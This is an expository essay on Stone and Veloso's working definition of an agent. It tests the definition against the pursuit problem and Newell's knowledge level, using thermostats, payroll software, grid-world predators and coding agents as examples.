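# Defining an agent by its goals, actions and domain knowledge: a working definition in AI and its limits

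## What the definition says and what it was written for

In everyday speech, an agent is someone who acts, often on another person's behalf. Artificial intelligence (AI), philosophy and biology use the word more broadly, to include people, animals, robots, companies and software. Researchers in these fields disagree about which systems qualify. This is awkward for those who study multiagent systems, in which several agents each choose their own actions, because they need to know what counts as an agent.

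In *Multiagent Systems*, a survey of the field, Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso (2000) defined an agent as "an entity, such as a robot, with goals, actions, and domain knowledge" that is "situated in an environment". They called the way it acts its "behavior", and added in brackets, "This is not intended as a general theory of agency."

The definition is a working one, adopted for a single piece of work, and readers should judge it by whether it serves that work. A general theory of agency would be much broader. It would let us determine, for any system, whether and why it is an agent, and where the agent begins and ends.

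### A framework for a young field

Stone and Veloso wrote for people new to multiagent systems and for designers who needed a way to organise existing systems. They put the age of the parent field, distributed AI, at less than two decades. They sorted multiagent systems by how alike the agents are and how much they communicate, which gives four scenarios, from identical agents that cannot communicate to varied agents that can.

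The definition supplies the terms for this sorting. Agents are homogeneous when they have the same goals, domain knowledge and possible actions, and heterogeneous when they differ in some of these. An agent may also have to model these three things in another, quite different agent to predict what it will do. So the definition includes goals, actions and domain knowledge because a designer can make agents differ in them. Stone and Veloso also require homogeneous agents to share a procedure for selecting actions, but the definition leaves this out, so it doesn't specify how an agent gets from its goals, knowledge and possible actions to a particular action.

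Stone and Veloso cite a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for the remark that AI has no generally accepted definition of "agent". The textbook's chapter on the subject, *Intelligent Agents*, gives its own definition, based on sensing and acting. Russell and Norvig add that they intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of sorting everything there is into agents and non-agents.

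### The 1997 and 2000 versions

The survey first circulated in December 1997 as Stone and Veloso's Carnegie Mellon University technical report *Multiagent Systems*. The journal *Autonomous Robots* published it in July 2000, and Stone lists the two as versions of one work. The definition is almost the same in both, though the 1997 version lacks "such as a robot". That version already had the disclaimer about a general theory, which was therefore not added for the journal's referees.

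Stone and Veloso most likely added "such as a robot" to suit the journal's new readers. They also added two reasons for using several agents that apply to robots in particular: robots can be in different places at once, and a team of simple robots may cost less than one elaborate machine. The phrase is only an example, so it doesn't change what counts as an agent.

Using a robot as the model of an agent may have led to a small change in wording. In 1997 Stone and Veloso wrote that a system with a single agent might still contain "several actuators, or even several robots", all under one central process. The 2000 version of the passage replaced the robots with "several physically separated components". A robot that is only part of a larger agent is a confusing example for readers who have been told to think of a robot as an agent.

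The survey around the definition also changed, but the three ingredients of an agent did not. The 1997 report called multiagent systems an "emerging" subfield and had only three scenarios, lacking the one for identical agents that communicate. It also ranked the centralised single-agent system as the most complex arrangement, on the grounds that spreading control over several agents lets each of them be simpler. The journal version drops that ranking.

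### The terms

In plain words the definition's seven terms come to this:

| Term | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| Entity | Anything that one can pick out as a single thing, such as a machine, a program, an animal or a firm. |
| Goal | A state of affairs that the agent's behaviour serves to bring about. |
| Action | Something the agent can do that makes a difference to its environment or to its own position there. |
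| Domain knowledge | What the agent knows about the environment and the task it deals with. |
| Situated | Having a place in an environment that the agent senses and acts on. |
| Environment | Everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect. |
| Behaviour | The way an agent acts. |

Stone and Veloso define only the term "behaviour", but their later usage clarifies some of the others. They describe identical agents as having the same "possible actions" but making different moves, so "actions" in the definition must mean the actions an agent can take. They also describe these agents as "situated differently in the world" because each gets different sensory input, so "situated" implies sensing, which the definition doesn't mention explicitly.

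*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, lists five things that an agent's behavior depends on: its prior knowledge, its goals or preferences, its abilities, the stimuli it receives and its past experience. The first three match Stone and Veloso's domain knowledge, goals and actions fairly well. Their definition covers stimuli only through the word "situated", and it leaves out past experience unless that counts as domain knowledge.

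Late in the survey, in a passage on a technique for modelling other agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, Stone and Veloso equate domain knowledge with beliefs and goals with desires. This is loose, since beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. It is also of limited help, because anyone unsure whether a thermostat has goals will be just as unsure whether it has desires.

"Environment" is harder to define. Stone and Veloso treat the agent as "itself part of the environment" but also give it "extra-environmental components", apparently to treat its goals, actions and knowledge separately. The meaning in the table excludes the agent from its environment, which agrees with Poole and Mackworth's view that an agent and its environment together make up a world.

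### Reports, stipulations and theories

How much these gaps matter depends on what sort of definition this is. Hitchcock's practical guide *Definition* distinguishes three things a person may be doing when defining a term: reporting how people already use it, stipulating how to take it in some context, or using the definition to advocate a position. The first two matter most here, and they fail in different ways.

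A report of usage is a hypothesis about what a term has meant, and as Hitchcock points out, it can be wrong. Errors are usually shown by counterexample. A report of what "agent" means would face one if it covered something that no competent speaker calls an agent, or left out something that they all do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three levels of accuracy: a definition may have no actual counterexamples, have no possible ones, or also capture the sense of the word. "Man is a laughing animal" meets none of these standards.

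The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) reports how the term "AI agent" is used. It collects the features that existing definitions cite most often and summarizes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. This summary would become outdated if people stopped using the term that way.

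A stipulation can't be refuted by counterexamples, because it isn't a claim about how the word was already used. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that raimexes are not rational. But a stipulation can still be too vague to apply or useless for its purpose, and its author can return to the word's ordinary sense partway through an argument.

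Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a practical stipulation of this sort in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They had to choose which commercial products to catalogue and found the existing definitions "nebulous". Rather than pick one or propose another, they set four criteria for inclusion: autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with an environment, and generality. To meet the goal complexity criterion, a product had to manage at least three tool calls (requests to run other software) on its own, working from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. This is a cut-off for a catalogue rather than a claim about where agency starts, so the way to criticise it is to show that it produced a bad catalogue.

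Definitions in law and public policy are also stipulations, but the stakes are higher because a rule can fail to cover the systems it was written to govern. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares legal and policy definitions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a kind of definition between reporting and stipulating, in which the author keeps the central uses of a term and settles the rest to suit a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrowing a phrase, calls the result a "good thing to mean" by the term. Its example is the ordered pair in mathematics, which set theorists define as a certain set of sets. That definition has odd consequences that no one had in mind when talking about pairs, but mathematicians accept them because it does everything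 they need a pair to do.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, turned Carnap's requirements into four tests for a working definition. It should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Wang used these tests to defend defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Peter Stone wrote one of the replies, twenty years after the survey. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, described Wang's article as an argument for one particular working definition and the research project attached to it.

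Stone and Veloso's definition of an agent fits best under explication. They keep the familiar core of the word, something that acts for the sake of a goal, and choose the rest to suit a survey of multiagent systems. To refute the definition, an objector would therefore have to show not only that some strange device meets it, but also that the device spoils the survey's classification. It probably would not, because the survey covers systems that their designers had already decided to treat as groups of agents. The survey seldom deals with borderline cases, so it has little need for a sharp boundary.

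A theory does not have this protection. Like a chemist's account of gold, it requires investigating the things themselves and not just the word. It can correct how people use the word, as chemistry does when it shows that fool's gold is not gold. But it can also fail in more ways. It can make false predictions, or be circular if it explains agents as things with goals and goals as what agents have. It can also list typical features without explaining why they belong together.

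### Five demands on a general theory

If the working definition is not a general theory, it helps to know roughly what such a theory would have to do. The five requirements below are meant for comparing definitions. No author proposed them as a set, and someone else might choose different ones.

1. It should tell agents from non-agents, and give the reason in each case. Stone and Veloso's definition yields an answer only after someone has decided what it takes to have a goal or to know something.

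2. It should settle where an agent begins and ends. If one computer steers four robots, there might be one agent, or four, or five, and a theory ought to supply grounds for choosing.

3. It should explain what makes a goal the system's own. Stone and Veloso describe hospital scheduling software in which separate agents represent nurses, who may want patients to go home sooner, and X-ray operators, who may want to keep their machines busy. One can ask whether the wish for shorter stays belongs to the software in any sense, or only to the nurse.

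4. It should help predict behaviour. Somebody who learns that a system is an agent ought to be able to expect something of it that they had no reason to expect before.

5. It should hold for animals, firms, robots and software alike. Multiagent research already mixes these, and Stone and Veloso's survey takes in human participants, mobile robots and programs that stand in for companies.

Some of the demands are easier to dispute than others. Russell and Norvig would presumably reject the first, since they treat "agent" as a tool for analysis, not as a category that divides the world into agents and non-agents. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for a general theory, and the sensible question is when the concept is useful. The fourth and fifth demands are also in tension, because the more kinds of thing a theory covers, the less informative it is likely to be about any one of them.

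### Four test cases

The same four systems will serve to try out each definition.

The thermostat senses the temperature of a room and turns a heater on or off to keep that temperature near a value a person chooses. The simplest models keep no record of what happened earlier.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) gives the example of a payroll program that uses a company's staff records to work out each employee's pay. The paper also describes a variant that starts itself on a certain day of the month.

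The grid-world predator is one of four pieces that move one square at a time on a grid, trying to surround a fifth piece, the prey. In a simple version that Stone and Veloso describe, each predator sees the prey but not the other predators, and heads for the nearest of the four squares next to the prey.

A coding agent is software that uses a language model, an AI system that generates text, to carry out requests such as fixing a faulty program. The model repeatedly chooses the next step, which may be reading a file, changing it, or running a command and looking at the result. Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogue, works this way through a computer's terminal.

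## How the definition counts agents in the pursuit problem

The grid-world predator comes from the pursuit problem, a game Benda and colleagues introduced in 1986. Researchers have since studied many variants of it. Stone and Veloso call it a "toy" domain and use it in all four of their scenarios. They change who controls the pieces each time, so the number of agents changes while the board stays much the same.

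### The rules

On each turn, each of the four predators and the prey can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and two pieces normally can't share a square. In the version Stone and Veloso draw, the grid wraps round, so a piece that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The predators win by surrounding the prey so it has no free square to move to. Fewer than four could do this only on a board with walls, where they could trap the prey against an edge or in a corner. The prey traditionally moves at random and sometimes stays put, which makes it slower than the predators.

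Stone and Veloso list seven features of the pursuit problem that vary between studies: what counts as a capture, the size and shape of the world, which moves are legal, whether the pieces move simultaneously or in turns, how much the predators can see, whether they can communicate, and how the prey moves. Moving in turns rather than simultaneously can determine whether a strategy works at all.

### One agent, four or five

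When a single program sees the whole board and moves all four predators, Stone and Veloso count it as one agent, with the predators as its moving parts. They count four agents if each predator has its own decision procedure.

The definition counts agents by where perceptions go and where actions come from. If every entity sends its perceptions to one central process and gets its actions from that process, "there is only a single agent: the central process", however many bodies it controls.

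The prey can change the count too. A prey that moves at random does nothing intentionally, so Stone and Veloso treat it as part of the environment. A prey that tries to escape has a goal of its own, and they allow the modeller to treat it as another agent. The same five pieces can therefore give at least five different answers:

| Who decides the predators' moves | Prey | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
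| One controller for all four | Random | 1 |
| One controller for all four | Tries to escape | 2 |
| One predator decides for itself and a second; the other two decide for themselves | Random | 3 |
| Each predator for itself | Random | 4 |
| Each predator for itself | Tries to escape | 5 |

Stone and Veloso don't work through the cases with two and three agents, but both follow from their test. Benda and colleagues allowed for the case with three, since in their version one predator could make another's decisions.

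The count can change during a chase. Osawa suggested in 1995 that predators should start by acting independently and, whenever they stop making progress, move on to communication, then negotiation, and finally control by one of them. By the central-process test, these predators would count as four agents at first and as one agent if one of them took control.

The test is less clear about what counts as a "process". The answer seems to depend on whether anything combines what the four predators perceive before choosing their moves. A process can't be a computer chip, because Stone and Veloso say that a multiagent system can run on a single processor. A simulated chase with four separate decision-makers may well be one program on one machine.

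In a later survey, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Panait and Luke instead require that agents can't always know everything the others know, including the others' internal states. Without that limit, they argue, separate agents could act in step as if they were "mere appendages of a single master controller".

The two criteria can give different results. Four predators might each run their own copy of a program, see the whole board and know each other's internal states. No central process gives them orders, so by Stone and Veloso's test there are four agents. Panait and Luke would not call this a multiagent problem, because each predator can work out exactly what the others will do. Stone and Veloso come close to this view when they write that agents which "all act as a unit" are essentially one agent.

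### What separate agents lose

On each turn, a predator has five choices, since it can move in one of four directions or stay put. One controller for four predators therefore chooses among 5⁴ = 625 joint moves, while a separate agent for each predator chooses among five. Together, the four separate agents still produce one of the 625 joint moves, but no agent chooses the joint move as a whole.

The difference between one controller and separate agents matters when two predators are next to the same empty square beside the prey. A controller can reject every joint move that sends both of them there. A separate agent that can't see its teammate doesn't know that they might both move to that square. If it can see its teammate, it still has to guess which way the teammate will go.

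In principle, a controller with access to everything the predators perceive can always do at least as well as separate agents, because it could run their four rules itself and send out the resulting moves. But a good rule for the controller is harder to find, because it faces many more situations. On a 30 by 30 board that wraps round, a predator that sees only the prey can be in 899 positions relative to it. Four predators can stand around the prey in 899 × 898 × 897 × 896 ways, or about 650 billion, and the controller needs a joint move for each. Panait and Luke give a smaller example, in which two agents with 100 possible states each form a team with up to 10,000.

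Yong and Miikkulainen (2009), in *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, compared the two kinds of control. They used three predators on a 100 by 100 board that wraps round, and a predator caught the prey by moving onto its square. By the final stage of training, the prey was as fast as the predators and always ran from the nearest one, so they could not catch it by chasing it in a pack. Neural networks controlled the predators and were evolved over many generations.

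In one version, a single network received the prey's position relative to all three predators and produced 15 outputs, five for each predator. In another, each predator had its own network, which received the positions of the prey and both teammates and produced five outputs. Each separate network therefore had full information about the board but controlled only one predator. Evolving a team that could catch the prey from all nine test positions took about 50% longer with the single network than with separate networks.

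Yong and Miikkulainen then also stopped giving each predator its teammates' positions. These teams evolved more than twice as fast as teams of separate networks that received the positions. Typically, two predators drove the prey towards a third, which blocked its way. Each predator needed to watch only the prey, because the prey's movements reflected what the other predators were doing. However, the experiment measured how quickly evolution found a successful team, not how good the best possible controller would be.

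They also measured how often a predator's move depended on its teammates' positions. It did over 90% of the time, both for the single network and for the separate networks that knew their teammates' positions, with no statistically significant difference. So an observer who looked only at how closely the predators' moves depended on one another could not have told the one-agent team from the three-agent team. The central-process test can tell them apart because it is based on how the designers connected the parts.

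### Greedy predators and stubborn prey

The simple predator among the four test cases follows what Stephens and Merx called the "local" strategy in 1990. Each predator picks its nearest square beside the prey without seeing the other predators, so two may pick the same square and block each other. Stone and Veloso report that the strategy isn't very successful.

Stephens and Merx tried two remedies. In their "distributed" strategy, the predator farthest from the prey picks the nearest of the four squares and announces its choice. The next farthest picks from the three that remain, and so on. This takes little communication and works much better, though it still fails in some situations. In their "central" strategy, three predators send everything they perceive to one central agent, which decides all the moves. This always succeeds, but needs far more communication.

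Stone and Veloso discuss the central strategy in their section on heterogeneous communicating agents, but they describe it as one controlling agent with "three executors". With enough communication, a multiagent system can therefore become a single agent.

Korf argued in 1992 that predators rarely need to cooperate explicitly, at least in this game. In Korf's policy, each predator greedily maximises its own score, which rises as it gets closer to the prey and farther from the other predators, so they tend to approach from different sides. The policy did very well, especially on boards with diagonal moves or hexagonal spaces.

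In *Evolving Behavioral Strategies in Predators and Prey*, Haynes and Sen (1996) let the prey evolve as well as the predators, and the prey evolved to keep moving in a straight line. Greedy predators couldn't catch it reliably, and neither could predators that had the chance to adapt to it. According to Stone and Veloso, Haynes and Sen concluded that Korf's solution depends on a prey that moves at random and so stays in roughly the same area.

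Stone and Veloso were not fully satisfied with this result, because on a board that wraps round, one predator could stand in the prey's path and wait while the other three closed in. They suspected that the evolutionary procedure had worked poorly, or that the predators needed to be able to reason more about the past.

Another paper by Haynes and Sen, *Learning Cases to Resolve Conflicts and Improve Group Behavior*, also complicates the explanation. They write that Korf replaced the random prey with one that moved as far as it could from the nearest predator. They attribute his success to the order of play, in which the prey moved first and the predators followed one at a time. When all the pieces move at once, greedy predators can get stuck. A predator directly behind another one in line with the prey is two squares from the prey, and any step sideways would make that three, so the greedy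 rule never sends it around the predator in front.

Haynes and Sen showed how severe this problem can be with a prey that never moved. Predators that only tried to reduce their distance from it captured it in 3 of 100 trials. Better rules for breaking ties raised this to 46. Haynes and Sen then let the predators learn from failed moves. A predator that ran into another stored the situation as a warning and took its next-best move when the situation came up again. These predators captured the still prey 97 times. Against the prey that moved in a straight line, they made 54 captures, or 66 if they had trained on that prey.

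The 3 captures don't measure the performance of Korf's own policy, because nothing pushed these predators apart. The experiments show that a purely greedy policy can fail badly, even against a prey that doesn't run. They are weaker evidence against Korf's claim about explicit cooperation, because the predators that made 97 captures never communicated.

### How the definition sorts the teams

These predators were homogeneous at first, with the same goal, possible moves and knowledge. But as they ran into each other, they stored different warnings. Stone and Veloso therefore count them as having become heterogeneous, because a difference in knowledge is enough.

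If the modeller counts an escaping prey as an agent, the system also becomes heterogeneous, even with no change to the predators' programs, because the prey and the predators have different goals.

A designer can use the classification to work out what one agent needs to find out about another. A predator can predict an identical teammate by working out what it would do itself, provided it knows what the teammate sees. The teammate may be predicting the predator in the same way, so this reasoning can go on forever. Vidal and Durfee devised a method in 1995 for cutting it short. If the other agent is of a different kind, the predator may have to start by watching it.

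### The modeller's choice

So the definition is useful for organising design choices, but only after the modeller has decided which things to treat as agents, and it gives little help with that decision.

The prey that moves in a straight line is hard to classify. Stone and Veloso discuss it among the preys that a modeller may treat as agents, since it evolved to avoid capture. But it responds to the predators no more than a randomly moving prey does, and Stone and Veloso treat a random prey as part of the environment. The goal of escaping is evident from how Haynes and Sen selected the prey, though an observer who saw only the board might not suspect it.

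Stone and Veloso's second example, robotic soccer, shows the modeller's role more clearly. A researcher may want to use the game to study a team of identical players that don't communicate. Stone and Veloso write that the researcher should then fix the other team's behaviour, and that "the opponents must not be modeled as agents". The opponents are still players trying to win, but the study requires that they not be counted as agents.

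Elsewhere Stone and Veloso say that even if there are "indeed other agents in the world", a single-agent system treats them as part of the environment. This suggests that something can be an agent whether or not anyone models it as one, but the definition gives no way to tell whether it is.

Schmidhuber's 1996 system has several learners, each of which treats the others as part of its environment. A learner tracks the reward it gets from its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and can return to an earlier policy that did better. The learners come to cooperate without modelling each other as agents. Stone and Veloso, viewing the system from outside, see it as multiagent, though from any one learner's point of view there is a single agent in a changing environment.

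In Schmidhuber's demonstration, each agent was a single connection inside a neural network, while Yong and Miikkulainen treated a whole network as one controller. Each choice suited its experiment, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

A predator in the grid world is an agent by the working definition if it chooses its own moves. It has a goal (capturing the prey), five possible actions and a little knowledge, which is that it should reach a square next to the prey. Having so little knowledge doesn't rule it out, since Stone and Veloso also count robots that gather pucks by reflex. But a central controller could collect what all four predators see, apply the same simple rule for each of them and send back the moves. The predators would then move exactly as before, but each would be only part of an agent.

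## Newell's earlier account of goals, actions and knowledge

Stone and Veloso's definition lists what an agent has but includes no rule for using those things to choose an action. Twenty years earlier, the AI researcher Allen Newell had described agents in very similar terms and had included such a rule. He did so in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which he gave at Stanford in August 1980. The address appeared in *AI Magazine* in 1981 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982.

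Newell's agent has a set of goals, a set of actions and a body, and it "processes its knowledge to determine the actions to take". In the address, "body" can mean either the physical body through which the agent acts on its environment, which Newell treats for simplicity as a set of actions, or a body of knowledge, which is everything the agent knows. When Newell lists the agent's parts again, he names "bodies of knowledge, goals and actions", almost exactly the three things that Stone and Veloso name.

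This likeness doesn't show that Newell influenced Stone and Veloso. All three worked at Carnegie Mellon University, but the two don't cite him where they give their definition. Newell also said that he based his account on how AI researchers already treated knowledge in their work, so all three may have drawn on the same habits of speech.

The two accounts differ over goals. Newell treats a goal as knowledge of some state of affairs in the environment. It differs from the agent's other knowledge only because the agent tries to bring that state about.

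### What a system level is

Newell's main subject was knowledge. AI researchers often said that a program "knew" something, but they had no agreed account of what that meant. Newell saw no consensus on any question of substance in the about 80 replies to a recent questionnaire on knowledge representation. He proposed that knowledge belongs to a separate level at which one can describe a computer system.

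Engineers already describe the same computer at several levels. At the circuit level they deal with voltages and currents, at the logic level with bits, and at the symbol level with the expressions in a program. Each level has a medium, components that process the medium, laws for combining the components into systems, and laws that determine how those systems behave. People can work at one level while knowing little about the others, as most programmers know little about circuits. But engineers can define everything at one level in terms of the level below.

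Newell thought that these levels were more than convenient summaries. Anyone can describe any object by its mass, ignoring its appearance, but an engineer can describe an electronic circuit as a system that processes bits only if the circuit works that way.

He placed the knowledge level directly above the symbol level:

| | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|
| System | Computer | Agent |
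| Medium | Symbols and expressions | Knowledge |
| Components | Memories and operations | Goals, actions and a body |
| Law of behaviour | Carrying out instructions in sequence | The principle of rationality |

### The principle of rationality

According to Newell's principle of rationality, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The principle doesn't specify a mechanism. Newell compared it to Fermat's principle in optics, by which light takes the quickest path, and which is compatible with detailed laws of how light travels. Unlike Fermat's principle, however, Newell's requires only an action that the agent knows will lead to a goal, not the best one.

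Here, "selecting" an action means adding it to a set of candidates, which other principles may then narrow. Newell added two principles. Under the first, if two actions both lead to the same goal, the agent selects both. Under the second, an agent with two goals keeps only the actions that are candidates for both.

Suppose a predator in the pursuit problem is two columns to the left of the prey and two rows below it. It has two goals for this turn: to get closer to the prey, and to avoid bumping into a teammate that is standing still on the square directly above. Its candidates are:

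- for getting closer: {up, right}
- for avoiding the teammate: {down, left, right, stay}
- for both goals: {right}

The predator therefore moves right, assuming it knows where its teammate is. The simple predator among the four test cases can't see its teammates, so even if it had both goals, it wouldn't know which moves would avoid a collision. Up and right would both remain candidates, and it might try to move up and fail. In Newell's account, an obstacle can stop an agent from carrying out an action, but it affects what the agent selects only if the agent knows about it. Haynes and Sen's predators gained this sort of knowledge when they stored a warning after a collision.

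If another teammate is standing on the square to the right, no move serves both goals. Newell suggested letting agents prefer some goals to others in such cases. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, an agent could calculate expected values or try to minimize the worst possible loss. Decision theorists and game theorists had already developed these ideas at length. But Newell concluded that no extension of the principle would determine the agent's action in every case.

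### Knowledge as what an observer ascribes

Newell then used the principle of rationality to define an agent's knowledge as whatever one can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. This defines knowledge by its function and leaves its physical form open.

A diagram in the address shows how an observer uses the principle to predict what an agent will do. The observer ascribes some knowledge, K, and some goals, G, to the agent, and can also see the agent's environment and the actions open to it. The agent contains a symbol system, S, which computes its actions. The observer has another symbol system, S′, which computes what an agent with K and G would do. The ascription is correct if the agent behaves as though it had K and G, and nothing physical in the agent or the observer is K itself.

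Newell doesn't say that S is the agent's knowledge, because knowledge has no clear limit. Someone who knows a chess position can work out whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so if the bishop moved, and so on. An observer who doesn't know how the player thinks can't say in advance where this will stop. A full list of what the player knows would be infinitely long, so no finite structure could contain it. Instead, the player has some stored data and some processes that can produce items on the list as needed. Clancey (1989) later insisted in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* that knowledge "is not a substance that can be stored".

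Despite this, observers find it easy to ascribe knowledge, because they live in the same world as the agent. They can imagine having the agent's goals, look at its surroundings and work out what they would do.

Newell's definition implies that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it has stored. This isn't true of people, since nobody who has just read a set of axioms knows all the theorems. Newell accepted this and called the knowledge level an approximation. It works well for predicting that people will find their way to their own bedrooms, but poorly for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

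The approximation also hides differences in skill. Basden (2001), in a critique also titled *The Knowledge Level*, points out that a chess novice who has learned the rules would know how to win just as well as an expert does, because the same conclusions follow from the rules for both. Newell's theory can explain the difference at the symbol level, by how each player processes this knowledge. But this makes his notion of knowledge too broad for Stone and Veloso, who want to class agents as different when their domain knowledge differs. A designer would surely want to distinguish a program that has only the rules of chess from one that also has a store of good opening moves.

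### Can an observer find out both goals and knowledge?

Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home on a wet day. He may not expect rain, he may not mind getting wet, or both may be true. If nothing else matters to him, his behaviour rules out only that he both expects rain and wants to stay dry.

So an observer has to ascribe goals and knowledge to the man together, because inferring either one requires an assumption about the other. Newell calls the principle of rationality a "functional equation for knowledge", but the man's goals are unknown in that equation too. Basden quotes Gaines's complaint that Newell's notions of rationality, goals and knowledge are "circularly derivable from one another".

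Newell's account limits which goals and knowledge an observer can attribute to an agent. He says that goals are fairly stable, that observers can infer them from behaviour, and that human adults can sometimes say what their goals are. Knowledge is about the environment, which the observer can also examine. Without these limits, the observer could choose new goals and knowledge to explain each action. The circularity would then make the principle useless for prediction, because any behaviour would count as rational.

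If the man saw the rain before leaving, and had also left his umbrella at home on four earlier wet days, he probably doesn't mind getting wet. The observer can then predict that he will leave it behind on the next wet day, and this prediction could turn out false. So the terms are circular as definitions, but an observer who keeps the goals fixed can still use them to make a testable claim.

Some uncertainty remains, because the man might hate carrying things even more than he hates getting wet. In that case, he might take a very light umbrella if someone offered him one. Basden reports Dietterich's objection that such predictions are extremely sensitive to mistakes about an agent's goals and knowledge.

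More observations of a thermostat's behaviour may not settle which goal and knowledge it has. Suppose it turns the heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees. Its goal might be to keep the room at 20 degrees, and it might know the temperature. But its goal might instead be to keep the room at 22 degrees, and it might always take the room to be two degrees warmer than it is. (Newell's "knowledge" can be mistaken, since he followed the AI practice of not distinguishing knowledge from belief.) Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. To choose between them, the observer would have to look at the dial or inside the device, or assume that the thermostat is accurate.

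Either way, a thermostat seems to be an agent by Newell's account, though a very limited one. The payroll program probably is too, since Newell says the knowledge level is useful for understanding all computer programs. Someone who knows a company's pay rules and staff records can predict an employee's pay without reading the program's code. If the program has a bug, the prediction may fail, and they have to look at the symbol level to find out why.

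### The lady and the tiger

Even an observer who knows all of an agent's goals and knowledge may be unable to predict what it will do. Newell called this "radical incompleteness" and illustrated it with Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*

In the story, a king catches his daughter's lover and makes him choose between two identical doors in an arena. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a lady he will marry. The princess finds out which door is which, but also learns that the lady is her chief rival. She signals to her lover which door to open, and he goes straight to it. The story ends without revealing what is behind that door.

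The princess wants her lover to live, and she wants to keep him from her rival. Signalling the lady's door serves the first goal, and signalling the tiger's door serves the second. No action serves both, so the principle of joint goals selects none. She does choose, but even a complete account of what she knows and wants doesn't determine which door. Newell didn't consider this a fault in the model, because nothing guarantees that a person's goals are compatible or that some higher principle will settle the conflict. Explaining her choice might require describing her mental processes, which belong to the symbol level.

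Basden replies that we can still form useful expectations. If we knew the princess was generous, we would expect her to choose the lady, and if we knew she was jealous, the tiger. Newell could accept this, because he allows for preferences between goals. But preferences only help if the princess has a settled one before she chooses, and she may not.

Basden also asks what use the knowledge level is if observers must add details from the symbol level, especially as Newell doesn't say how much they need to add. Newell's answer is that people usually know very little about what goes on inside one another, so an incomplete method of prediction may be the best they have. They already mix the two levels in everyday life, for example by allowing for forgetfulness or for worse decisions under time pressure.

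According to Newell, lower levels don't have this problem, because a full description of a program determines what it will do. Basden disputes this with the example of a program that stores a value in memory, releases that memory and later tries to use the value. Another program may have changed the value in the meantime, and a description of the first program's symbols wouldn't explain the change. Newell does say, however, that errors at one level can cause behaviour that can't be explained at the level above. Cases like Basden's are faults at the symbol level, whereas a person with conflicting goals isn't malfunctioning.

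### Why not use a utility function?

A utility function may look like an easy remedy. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. If the princess assigns 5 to her lover's marriage and 3 to his death, she will signal the lady's door.

Newell rejected this in a footnote. He agreed that one can construct formal systems that always yield a choice, but he thought they do so by assuming a complete set of preferences that directly specifies what the agent will select in every situation. They don't explain the choice by connecting actions to goals through what the agent knows about its environment. He wrote that this "actually abandons the enterprise".

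Newell's objection is a good one if the only way to find the princess's numbers is to see which door she chooses, because the numbers would then describe her choice without predicting it. It is weaker if the numbers stay the same over many choices, because her choice would still depend on what she knows. If she learned that a guard had swapped the lady and the tiger, she would signal the other door, even though her numbers hadn't changed. Newell also accepted expected values as a way to deal with risk, so his objection is strongest against the assumption that every agent already has a complete ranking of outcomes, including outcomes it has never had to compare.

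### A hypothesis and a convention

Newell's aims were much more ambitious than Stone and Veloso's. He proposed as a scientific hypothesis that the knowledge level exists, and said that, like other scientific claims, it could be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew". Stone and Veloso only adopted a convention for their survey, and their classification would be just as useful if there were no knowledge level.

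The main criticism of Newell's realism, made by Basden, is that Newell asserted it without justifying it. It also seems to conflict with his definition of knowledge, which refers to what an observer can ascribe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar way of predicting behaviour, the intentional stance, but Newell noted that Dennett treated such levels as dependent on the observer. Newell insisted that they exist "as much as anything exists". Basden's companion paper, also titled *The Knowledge Level* (2001), quotes Newell's complaint, made about ten years later, that "no one has taken seriously" the idea that the knowledge level was not an invention.

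Newell argues in his address that levels in general are real. Only some circuits have a logic level, and which ones do doesn't depend on the observer. Similarly, an observer can ascribe goals and knowledge to anything, but the ascription is correct only if the system behaves accordingly. So whether a system has a knowledge level, and how closely that level describes it, depends on the system.

This shows that the observer can be wrong, which is important. It doesn't show that there is only one correct ascription, as the two descriptions of the thermostat illustrate. It also doesn't show that the knowledge level is the same kind of thing as the levels below it. Newell listed four features that the other levels share, and admitted that the knowledge level lacks all of them:

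- A full description at the level determines the system's behaviour.
- The behaviour results from what each component does locally.
- Systems behave differently because they combine their components differently.
- The medium is a passive physical state that components change.

He thought these exceptions would strain the notion of a level but not invalidate it. But he also held that a real level comes with a technology that lets engineers use routine methods to build a system matching a specification at that level. He wrote that a comparable method for rational agents was "still mostly hope", so by his own standard the case for the knowledge level was unfinished.

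Neural networks raise a different problem. Newell placed the knowledge level immediately above the symbol level, but Basden notes that neural networks can produce results that are meaningful at the knowledge level without using symbols in Newell's sense. For example, Yong and Miikkulainen evolved predators whose moves an observer can explain by the goal of catching the prey, although the predators' networks contain no symbolic rules for catching it. The coding agent is partly similar, because its language model is a neural network. This counts against Newell's view that the symbol level lies directly beneath the knowledge level more than against the knowledge level itself.

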